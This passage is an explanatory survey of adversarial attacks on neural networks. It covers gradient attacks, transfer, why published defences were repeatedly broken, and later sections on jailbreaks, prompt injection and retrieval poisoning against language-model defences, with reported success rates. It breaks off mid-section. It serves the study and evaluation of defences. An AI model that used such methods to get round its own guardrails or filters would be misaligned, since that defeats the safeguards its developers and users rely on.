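# Adversarial attacks on deep learning: why attack and defence keep alternating, and attacks that cause unpredictable behaviour

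## What is an adversarial attack, and how is one made?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change to the model's input that makes the output wrong. The change is called a perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known early case, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) changed the pixels in a photograph of a school bus too slightly for a person to notice, and a neural network then labelled the bus an ostrich. They reported the result in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *Malevolent Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, describes it for general readers.

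Researchers usually test attacks on pictures, but an attacker can also alter a sound recording, an email or a PDF file that carries malicious code. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, use "adversarial example" for any input that someone has altered, within some constraint, to deceive a model in use. Without the constraint, the attacker could replace the bus with a photograph of an ostrich, and the label "ostrich" would be correct.

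### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

Most of the research concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values), computes a score for every label on a fixed list, and outputs the label with the highest score. The scores depend on the model's parameters, $\theta$. In deep learning, the model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple arithmetic and can have millions of parameters.

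Training sets these parameters using the loss, $J(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how wrong the model is on an example with a known label $y$. The loss is close to zero when the model gives nearly all its probability to the right label, and it grows as probability shifts to the wrong ones.

A gradient is a list of slopes. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters has one slope for each parameter, which is how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly computes this gradient and changes every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient, can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J$, which has one slope for each pixel. An attacker can therefore hold the parameters fixed and change the pixels to increase the loss.

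The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the limit on how far the pixels may move. The most common measure is the max norm, written $\ell_\infty$, which lets every pixel change at once but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Biggio and Roli (2017) note in *Wild Patterns* that a limit on the summed change ($\ell_1$) tends to produce large changes to a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper, while the max norm and the ordinary Euclidean distance ($\ell_2$) spread a faint blur over the whole image.

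With a budget in place, the attacker's task fits on one line, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their treatment:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; J(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of perturbations that the budget allows. This is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label and lowers the loss for that label instead. Finding the true maximum is hard because a deep network's loss is an irregular function of as many variables as the image has pixel values. Attackers therefore approximate it, and two approximations have become standard.

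### One step or many

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, treated the loss near the picture as if it were a plain, even slope. On an even slope, with a separate limit on each pixel, the best move is easy to find: push every pixel the full distance $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

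The sign function discards the steepness of each slope and keeps only its direction, plus or minus. The max norm measures only the largest change to any pixel, so the attacker can also move pixels with gentle slopes by the full amount allowed without making the perturbation larger under that norm. The attack takes a single gradient computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues found that it was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. They used $\varepsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, they used $\varepsilon = 0.25$. A simple one-layer classifier got 99.9 percent of the attacked digits wrong. A deeper network of a type called maxout got 89.4 percent wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its mistakes,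 although the same kind of network gets only about 1 percent of ordinary digits wrong. Even with a budget of 0.25, people can still read the digits easily, because the images are almost pure black and white.

Real loss surfaces bend, so one long stride along the initial slope may miss much higher ground nearby. Projected gradient descent replaces the stride with short steps of size $\alpha$, and the attacker recomputes the gradient after each one:

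$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The method is called "descent" because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves any pixel outside the budget back to the edge of it. Suppose the budget is 0.03, the step is 0.01 and a pixel starts at 0.50. Three steps up take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection returns it to 0.53, but the pixel can still come down if the slope changes sign later.

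The attacker can also start from a random point inside the budget, repeat the run several times and keep the most damaging result. Mądry and colleagues used such restarts to test the attack. They attacked individual images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using 100,000 random starting points per image. The runs ended at many widely separated peaks of nearly the same height. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better. They proposed projected gradient descent as the standard attack for tests and for adversarial training, where a model learns from attacked inputs. They acknowledge that the experiments do not rule out an isolated, much higher peak that gradient steps rarely reach. The experiments also covered only two small image collections.

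Accounts of the repeated attack's origin differ. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with the iterative extension of the fast gradient sign method in 2016. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli point out that they and others had used projected gradients against other kinds of classifier some years before.

### Why a chosen perturbation succeeds where noise fails

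Classifiers usually tolerate the noise that cameras and microphones add to their signals, yet a perturbation no larger than that noise can make the output badly wrong. A model small enough to work through by hand shows why.

Suppose the model has 1,000 inputs and computes its score as a weighted sum, $s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{1000} x_{1000}$. Some weights are positive and some negative, and their average size is 0.1. A positive score means "bus" and a negative score means "not a bus". One photograph scores 0.6, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01.

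To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 0.01 from every input with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to every input with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only $0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.001$ on average, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the model no longer reports a bus. If each change instead had the same sign as its weight, the score would rise by 1.0. Goodfellow and colleagues give the general formula $\varepsilon m n$ for the change in score, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each input, $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs.

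If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, every input still moves by 0.01, so the perturbation is exactly as large as the attacker's by the max norm. But about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so most of them cancel. The imbalance in 1,000 coin tosses is typically about $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. If the weights are all of similar size, the score therefore moves by about $32 \times 0.001$, or 0.03, to near 0.57 or 0.63, and the model still classifies the photograph as a bus. To match the attacker's effect, random noise would have to land about thirty standard deviations from its average.

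The gap widens with the number of inputs, because the aligned shift grows in proportion to $n$ and the random one only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the aligned shift is almost 400 times as large as the random one.

Real models behave much as the arithmetic suggests. The fast gradient sign method is exact for a linear model, and when Goodfellow and colleagues used it on one that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. Szegedy and colleagues compared attacks with random noise of the same size on small neural networks. The networks misclassified all the digits altered to fool them but only about 2 percent of the noisy ones. Training on noise doesn't help much either. After Goodfellow's group trained a maxout network on digits with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to every pixel,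 it still misclassified 86.2 percent of the fast-gradient examples.

It is less clear how closely a deep network resembles a weighted sum. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the resemblance is close, because engineers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train, and that this linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. The experiments in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict the strict form of that claim. Many networks are made up of flat pieces joined at creases. If the linear explanation held exactly, a picture and its adversarial version would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and the path between them crossed more creases than a path in a random direction. The worked example is therefore exact for a linear model but only a guide for a deep one. In a deep network, many small changes still add up, but the slope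 changes along the way, which is a good reason to recompute it at every step.

### What the attacker has to know

Both gradient attacks, as described so far, need the model's parameters. An attack made with full knowledge of the model is a white-box attack. Real attackers often lack that knowledge, but researchers still test white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen.

In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals but can often send inputs and read the outputs, perhaps with a limit on the number of tries. Biggio and Roli stress that such an attacker still knows something about the target. For example, someone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels, and if they also know that it sorts animals, they can guess what kind of pictures it was trained on. Biggio and Roli use "grey box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker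 who knows the type of model but not its parameters.

One black-box method is to query the target model repeatedly and learn from its answers. Another relies on transfer, which is when an adversarial example made on one model also works against a different one. In this method, the attacker collects some suitable data, uses the target model to label it, trains a substitute model on the labelled data, runs a white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting example to the target.

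A simple substitute can be enough. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (first presented in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. They trained substitutes on only 100 files, a fifth as many as the target had learned from, and evaded the target almost as often as an attacker with perfect knowledge of it did.

In the linear picture, a perturbation made for one model can work on another because its direction matters far more than the exact point it reaches, and models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so they are vulnerable in the same directions. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this by making adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and testing them on a simple one-layer classifier. When both models erred, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6 percent of the time. A third, much less linear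 model agreed with the maxout network in 54.3 percent of such cases. The linear account explains a good part of transfer, but not all of it. Because examples transfer, keeping a model secret protects a system less than its defender would hope.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting the data a model learns from, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can make the model perform badly in general, or it can plant a backdoor. A model with a backdoor works normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose, such as a mark on a stop sign, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's current official vocabulary for the field, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), lists poisoning separately from evasion, its term for attacks on the inputs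 of a model already in use.

A poisoner needs access to the training data or the model before deployment, while an evader only needs to control something the finished model will receive, such as a file, a sound or an object in front of a camera. From here on, this report covers attacks on inputs.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Biggio and Roli, and Tekeste and colleagues, trace the field's beginning to junk email in about 2004. Both correct the many papers that date it to 2014, when deep-learning researchers noticed the altered photographs.

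In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. Their filter added up evidence from the words in a message, much as the bus model adds up its inputs. The spammer's best reply was to insert the words that the filter treated as the strongest evidence of an innocent message. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in one collection when they were unaltered, and all 481 when the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each.

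A second filter, which took the spammer's strategy into account, brought the misses back to 93. It had a large advantage because its designers knew exactly what the spammer would do. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns in the word-adding game, the game never stabilised. Words that had looked innocent became suspicious as soon as spammers used them. Spammers then dropped those words, which made them look innocent again, and the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels.

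In 2013, two groups with different aims extended adversarial attacks to neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, expecting the object or its background to change in a meaningful way, but the changes they found were almost invisible. Their search used a slow, general-purpose optimisation method. The fast gradient sign method, which soon followed, needed only one gradient computation.

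Biggio and Roli argue that searching for the smallest change that fools a model suits a study of the model's sensitivity, but not a test of its security. A real attacker who can change an input up to some limit will use the full amount to make the model as confident as possible in its wrong answer. A security test should therefore plot the model's accuracy as that limit increases.

Biggio and colleagues came from computer security. Their PDF detectors counted certain keywords in a file. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, so the attacker could only add content. Against a linear detector, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough. Neural networks seemed much harder to fool at first, because their output hardly varied over large regions and the attack had no slope to follow. The attack succeeded far more often when the researchers added a term that drew the malicious file towards the features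 of legitimate ones.

A claim of safety prompted this work. Earlier in 2013, two of the paper's eight authors, Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov, had built a nonlinear PDF detector, and the strongest attack they could think of succeeded on only 0.025 percent of malicious files. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinearity, which seemed too complicated for an attacker to invert. But their attack was suited to linear models, and an attacker can use the gradient to find which changes to make against a nonlinear one. In a later paper of their own, Šrndić and Laskov used the gradient attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable.

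## Why have published defences kept being broken?

Research on defending neural networks has mostly followed the same pattern as Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector. One group publishes a defence that stops nearly every attack in tests. Months or a couple of years later, another group changes the attack and most of the protection disappears.

### Defensive distillation

The first well-known case was defensive distillation, a training method. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that the method cut the success rate of an attack on one network from 95 percent to less than 0.5 percent. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the method also stopped the fast gradient sign method, which the original tests had not included.

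The method changes the last step of a classifier, the softmax, which turns the scores $z_i$ for the labels into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The "temperature" $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with probabilities. A badly written digit might get 80 percent for "7" and 20 percent for "1". The defender then trains a second network on these softer labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it. The softer labels were meant to teach the second network a smoother function, which small changes to the input would affect less.

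The tests seemed to support this. Papernot's group found that the gradients an attacker follows had shrunk by a factor of $10^{30}$. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the shrinkage to the size of the network's scores. Training divides every score by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make its scores about 100 times as large. After training, the temperature is set to 1, so the scores stay that large.

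Suppose a network scores the right label 5 points above its only rival. The rival's probability is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7 percent, so the loss still has a small slope that an attacker can follow. If all the scores are 100 times as large, the lead is 500 points and the rival's probability is about $10^{-217}$, which the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use rounds to zero. The slope is then zero for every pixel, so it no longer shows the attacker how to change the image. But the ranking of the labels is the same, so every altered image that would have fooled the network still fools it. Hiding the information that an attack uses to find adversarial examples, without removing the examples themselves, is called gradient masking.

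Once Carlini and Wagner understood the problem, they fixed the attack with two small changes. They divided the scores by 100 before the softmax and simplified the attack's rule for choosing pixels. Its success rate on distilled digit classifiers rose from 0.45 to 96.4 percent, and it changed 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. Their later paper *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three stronger attacks that succeeded every time on networks with and without distillation.

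### Ten detectors

Classifying attacked images correctly was proving very hard, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such methods from seven papers.

Some of the detectors were neural networks trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. Two of these caught about 98 percent of attacked MNIST digits, even from a strong attack, as long as the attacker ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then designed an adaptive attack, meaning one aimed at the detector too. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single model with eleven labels, ten for the digits and one for "adversarial", and searched for images that got a wrong digit label. They succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10 to 13 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

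Other detectors relied on statistics. One used principal component analysis, which expresses each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the collection to those that vary least. In attacked MNIST digits, the last patterns were unusually strong. This was because the border pixels of a natural digit are almost always zero (black), and standard attacks alter them slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no black border, the difference vanished. Another detector blurred each image before classifying it. Blurring is arithmetically the same as adding a layer to the front of the network, so an attacker could include that layer when computing the attack.

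The hardest detector to beat used dropout, which switches off a random selection of a network's units. It ran each image through the network about 30 times and rejected the image if the answers varied too much. It caught 60 percent of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They then sampled several versions of the network, each with a different fixed set of units switched off, and looked for a perturbation that fooled all of them. This second attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be five times as large as before, although people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

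Most of the other nine added little or nothing. Six of the ten also did much worse than originally reported, even against an attacker who did not know a defence was in use. One had caught 99 percent of examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, it caught 81 percent and raised false alarms on 28 percent of ordinary images. In such cases, the original tests had used attacks that were too weak.

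### Masked gradients and how attackers get round them

By 2018, researchers had begun to test their defences against repeated gradient attacks, and new defences appeared that withstood them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. All nine were claimed to have white-box security, but none had a proof. Seven depended on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, only partly, with an attack that succeeded 45 percent of the time. Later accounts sometimes leave out this exception. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), for instance, credits them with circumventing all seven. The other two defences were both forms of adversarial training, and the claims made for them held up.

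Some of the seven defences broke the gradient with a step that has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If the pixel rises from 0.66 to 0.69, the code doesn't change, so the slope is zero. A little further up, a digit flips, and the slope there is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps between the pixel and the loss, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

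The standard answer is to approximate the step, but only when computing the gradient. The attacker runs the image forward through the real defence, jumps included, and on the way back replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that roughly follows it. Many defences try to clean an image before classifying it, and for these the substitute can be very crude. If $g$ is the cleaning step and $f$ the classifier, then $g(x)$ is close to $x$, so the attacker can treat $g$ as a step that does nothing and has a slope of 1:

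$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the image at that point in the attack. The resulting slopes are slightly wrong, and the attack usually needs more steps, but it still succeeds. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel changing by more than 0.031, thermometer encoding had seemed to give 50 percent robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that a model gets right). Athalye and colleagues reduced it to zero. The defence's original evaluation had given 80 percent when the encoding was combined with adversarial training, and they reduced this to 30. That is worse than the 47 percent for adversarial training alone, because the combined model had trained only against an attack that the encoding hampered.

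Other defences used chance. One enlarged each image by a small random amount and padded it at random before classification. The gradient from a single run tells the attacker how to fool the network for one particular size and position, which the next run will not repeat. The second standard answer is therefore to average the gradient over many random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[f(t(x))\right] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

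Here $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are random transformations drawn in the same way as the defence draws them. Averaging tends to cancel out the effects peculiar to one draw, as it did with the coin-toss noise in the bus example, and leaves the attacker with a direction that works for nearly all of them. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defence, described an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible", and the strongest attack it tested left the network with 32.8 percent accuracy. With averaging, accuracy fell to zero, and every attacked image got the wrong label that the attackers had chosen for it.

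Masking often leaves traces in a defence's own published results. A white-box attacker can do anything that a black-box attacker can, so a white-box attack should never do worse. Yet the adversarially trained thermometer network kept 80 percent accuracy under the white-box attack in its own paper, and only 67 percent under adversarial examples transferred from another model. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: an attack that takes one large step beats one that takes many small steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails, even though it could replace the whole picture.

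### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

Authors responded to the criticism by reporting adaptive attacks on their own defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The group then chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, one for each distinct idea, and circumvented all of them. They report every defence they initially selected, so they did not pick the cases by outcome.

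The table gives four of the thirteen, all tested on CIFAR-10. The second row uses a budget of 0.01, and the others use about 0.031.

| Defence | What it did | Robust accuracy its authors reported | After the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | Kept only the strongest signals in each layer | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Combined networks trained to differ in how they rank the wrong labels | 48.4% | 0% |
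| Error Correcting Codes | Had many networks spell out the label as a code | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixup Inference | Blended the input with other images and averaged the answers | about 57% | 43.9% |

Most of the failures had mundane causes. Ensemble Diversity ran its gradient attacks for only ten steps. When Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, accuracy fell from 48 to 26 percent. Using 250 steps lowered it to 10 percent, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7. A different attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, reduced it to zero. The implementation of Error Correcting Codes took logarithms in a way that made the gradients numerically unstable, and much of the attack consisted of removing those operations. Mixup Inference averaged the finished perturbations from several failed attacks, when it needed to average the gradient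 at every step. The underlying network scored 42.5 percent without mixing, so the defence had added almost nothing.

K-Winners-Take-All differed because its designers had masked the gradient on purpose. A tiny change to the input switches different signals on and off, so the loss jumps abruptly and the gradient at any one point is useless to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image, which smoothed out the jumps.

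The group needed no new techniques to break the thirteen defences, and concluded that the problem was how people had tested them. Researchers often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own, perhaps because earlier papers had shown only the final successful attack and not how it was developed. The group also concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen.

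### AutoAttack and its limits

A few weeks later, Croce and Hein (2020) argued nearly the opposite in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They thought even careful authors misjudged their defences because every test required them to choose settings, and they often chose badly. The usual test was projected gradient descent with a fixed step size, which overshoots if the step is too large and stalls if it is too small. The usual loss also goes flat when a network is very confident, as it did with distillation.

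Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve them when progress slows. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that makes random changes and uses no gradient, so masking cannot stop it. One of the two gradient attacks also replaces the usual loss with a ratio:

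$$-\,\frac{z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{rival}}}{z_{\text{highest}} - z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the correct label's score minus the highest score among the other labels, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, both grow a hundredfold and the ratio stays the same, so scaling up the scores cannot accidentally protect a network as it did with distilled networks.

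Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than published, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 percentage points. AutoAttack needed a manageable amount of compute and tested every defence the same way, so defences could be compared for the first time. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the public leaderboard RobustBench had by then used it to rate more than 120 models.

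AutoAttack's designers proposed it only as a "minimal test", and a recent case shows how a defence can do well on a fixed test without being as robust as it appears. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies a defence that gives every real label a dummy twin, so that a ten-label classifier has twenty outputs. Training steers attacked images of cats towards "dummy cat", and whenever the network outputs "dummy cat", the system reports "cat". AutoAttack tries to push the score for "cat" below that of another output. The easiest one to raise is "dummy cat", so the system still gives the right answer. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the defence kept 58.61 percent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. When Yu and colleagues used an attack that pushes down "cat" and "dummy cat" together, accuracy fell to 29.52 percent. About half of the apparent robustness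 had come from the mismatch between the test and the defence. Noticing this required studying the defence itself, as Tramèr's group would have predicted.

### The same pattern in language models

Defences for language models deal with two main threats. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document or message that the model will read while working for someone else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections.

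Three of the twelve defences add wording to the prompt, for example to mark which text the model should trust. Three train the model further on known attacks. Four put a separate filter model before or after the main one. Two depend on something the attacker supposedly does not know, such as a hidden test that the model fails if an injected instruction has distracted it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Their tests generally used fixed lists of old attacks, or general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence.

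Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack and picked those most likely to work on each defence. The first follows gradients, as attacks on images do, but it is unreliable on text because an attacker cannot change a word by a small amount. The second trains a language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks. The third is an evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps rewriting the most promising attempts. In the fourth, people write the attacks.

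Seven of the defences were tested on the same prompt-injection benchmark, all with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table compares the benchmark's own fixed attack with the evolutionary search.

| Defence | Type | Success of the fixed attack | Success of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | 15% | 90% |
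| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 0% | 89% |

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent, and the search raised it to 96 percent. Reinforcement learning beat Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the other two defences based on training, in every case. It beat RPO, a prompt designed to block jailbreaks, 98 percent of the time. The Data Sentinel paper reported almost no missed injections, but the trained attacker redirected the model about as well as it would have with no defence.

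Some defences did help with a stronger model. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75 percent of cases with no defence, but in 47 percent with Spotlighting and 49 percent with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search would have closed the gap, though they did not run one. PIGuard and the Protect AI Detector each also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74 to 39 percent. The researchers left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on them would be bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

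For the human test, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. The entrants and the search had 29 combinations of task, model and defence in common. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29, while the search, with up to 800 queries for each, succeeded on 69 percent. The comparison favours the humans because it sets hundreds of entrants against a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

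Attackers also needed many tries to succeed. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1 percent of submissions worked when the system was undefended and 0.4 percent when MELON was in place. Other defences did not lower the success rate. With PromptGuard protecting Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8 percent of submissions worked, compared with 9.3 percent without it.

A simple program finds adversarial images far better than any person could, but in 2025 skilled people were still better than programs at attacking language models. An automatic test such as AutoAttack would therefore be an even weaker guarantee of robustness for language models than it is for image classifiers.

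In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) took the unusual step of breaking their own defence. They designed it to protect systems that look up documents before answering a question. An attacker can plant false documents for such a system to find, corrupting what the model reads without changing its training. The defence had three layers: a check on each new document, a ranking of the retrieved documents by trustworthiness, and a vote among three language models from different companies. It cut a published attack's success rate from 79 percent to 1 percent.

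Mohanty and colleagues then let the attacker adapt. Changing the formatting of the planted documents, but not their false claims, got all 500 test documents past the first layer. The attack now succeeded 62 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent on a system with no defence. The later layers did not provide independent protection, because the ranking and all three voting models relied on the same corrupted set of documents. In the worst case, the models agreed with one another 96 percent of the time while the attack succeeded almost 99 percent of the time.

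### Why the tests mislead

Published defences have kept being broken partly because the defender has to settle on a design, which the attacker can then study. Dalvi and colleagues' second spam filter did well because its designers knew the spammer's strategy. When a defence is published, the attacker is the one who knows the other side's strategy. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that there is no way through, while an attacker needs to find only one.

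Researchers may assume too much when they test a defence against attackers who know its details, because real attackers may not know them. In tests of MELON with Llama 3.3 as the protected model, secrecy helped, but most attacks still worked. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76 percent of the time without being told about the defence, and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it.

A second cause is what a failed attack can establish. Write $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false, and let $\delta_A$ be the perturbation that some attack $A$ finds. For a classifier $f$, then,

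$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta) = y\}\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta_A) = y\}\Big]$$

The left side is the true robust accuracy, the share of images that survive every perturbation within the budget. The right side is the accuracy measured with attack $A$, which can never be lower than the true figure. A bug, a poor step size or a masked gradient can therefore only make a defence look better, so these errors don't cancel out over many papers as ordinary experimental mistakes might. If conferences prefer papers with high robust accuracy, they will also tend to select defences whose tests went wrong.

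The way authors combine results from several attacks can also hide a weakness. Suppose one attack fools a model on half of the images and a second attack fools it on the other half. Reporting only the best single attack gives a robust accuracy of 50 percent, but an attacker who tries both will succeed on every image, so the correct figure is zero. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend taking the best attack for each image separately.

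Researchers also have to attack their own defences. They have usually spent months trying to make the defence work, so a failed attack looks like good news. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner urged designers to find out why an attack fails before trusting the result. Few did, and outsiders could not easily check because the designers of seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study had not released their code. Carelessness is not the only cause, though, as Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow published testing guidelines could still get the tests wrong.

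Researchers have also had to relearn this lesson in each new area. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language-model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes the same problem in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had tested those defences with fixed attacks and settings, and simple adaptations recovered substantially more of the data.

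Better testing would have prevented most of the false claims, but it would not have made the models robust. Tramèr and colleagues reduced most of the thirteen defences they attacked to the accuracy of an undefended network. Masked gradients and weak tests had usually hidden the fact that a defence added no robustness.

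## Is there a deeper reason why no fix has been found?

Many different defences have failed, which suggests that the problem is not specific to any one design. Researchers have looked for a cause in the geometry of images, the training data, the size of models and the way networks store what they learn. They have not agreed on one, and several could operate together. Some theorems seem to rule out robustness, but they rest on assumptions that photographs may not meet. Other results show only that robustness requires more data or computing power.

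### Geometry in high dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied how a model can get almost every input right even though nearly all of them are close to one it gets wrong. They used an artificial task in which every input is a point on one of two spheres with the same centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on. In the main experiments each point has 500 coordinates, compared with three for a point on an ordinary globe.

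On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1. With 500 coordinates, the average square is 1/500, so a typical coordinate is about 0.045 in size. Whichever direction we call north, nearly every point lies within about five degrees of the equator.

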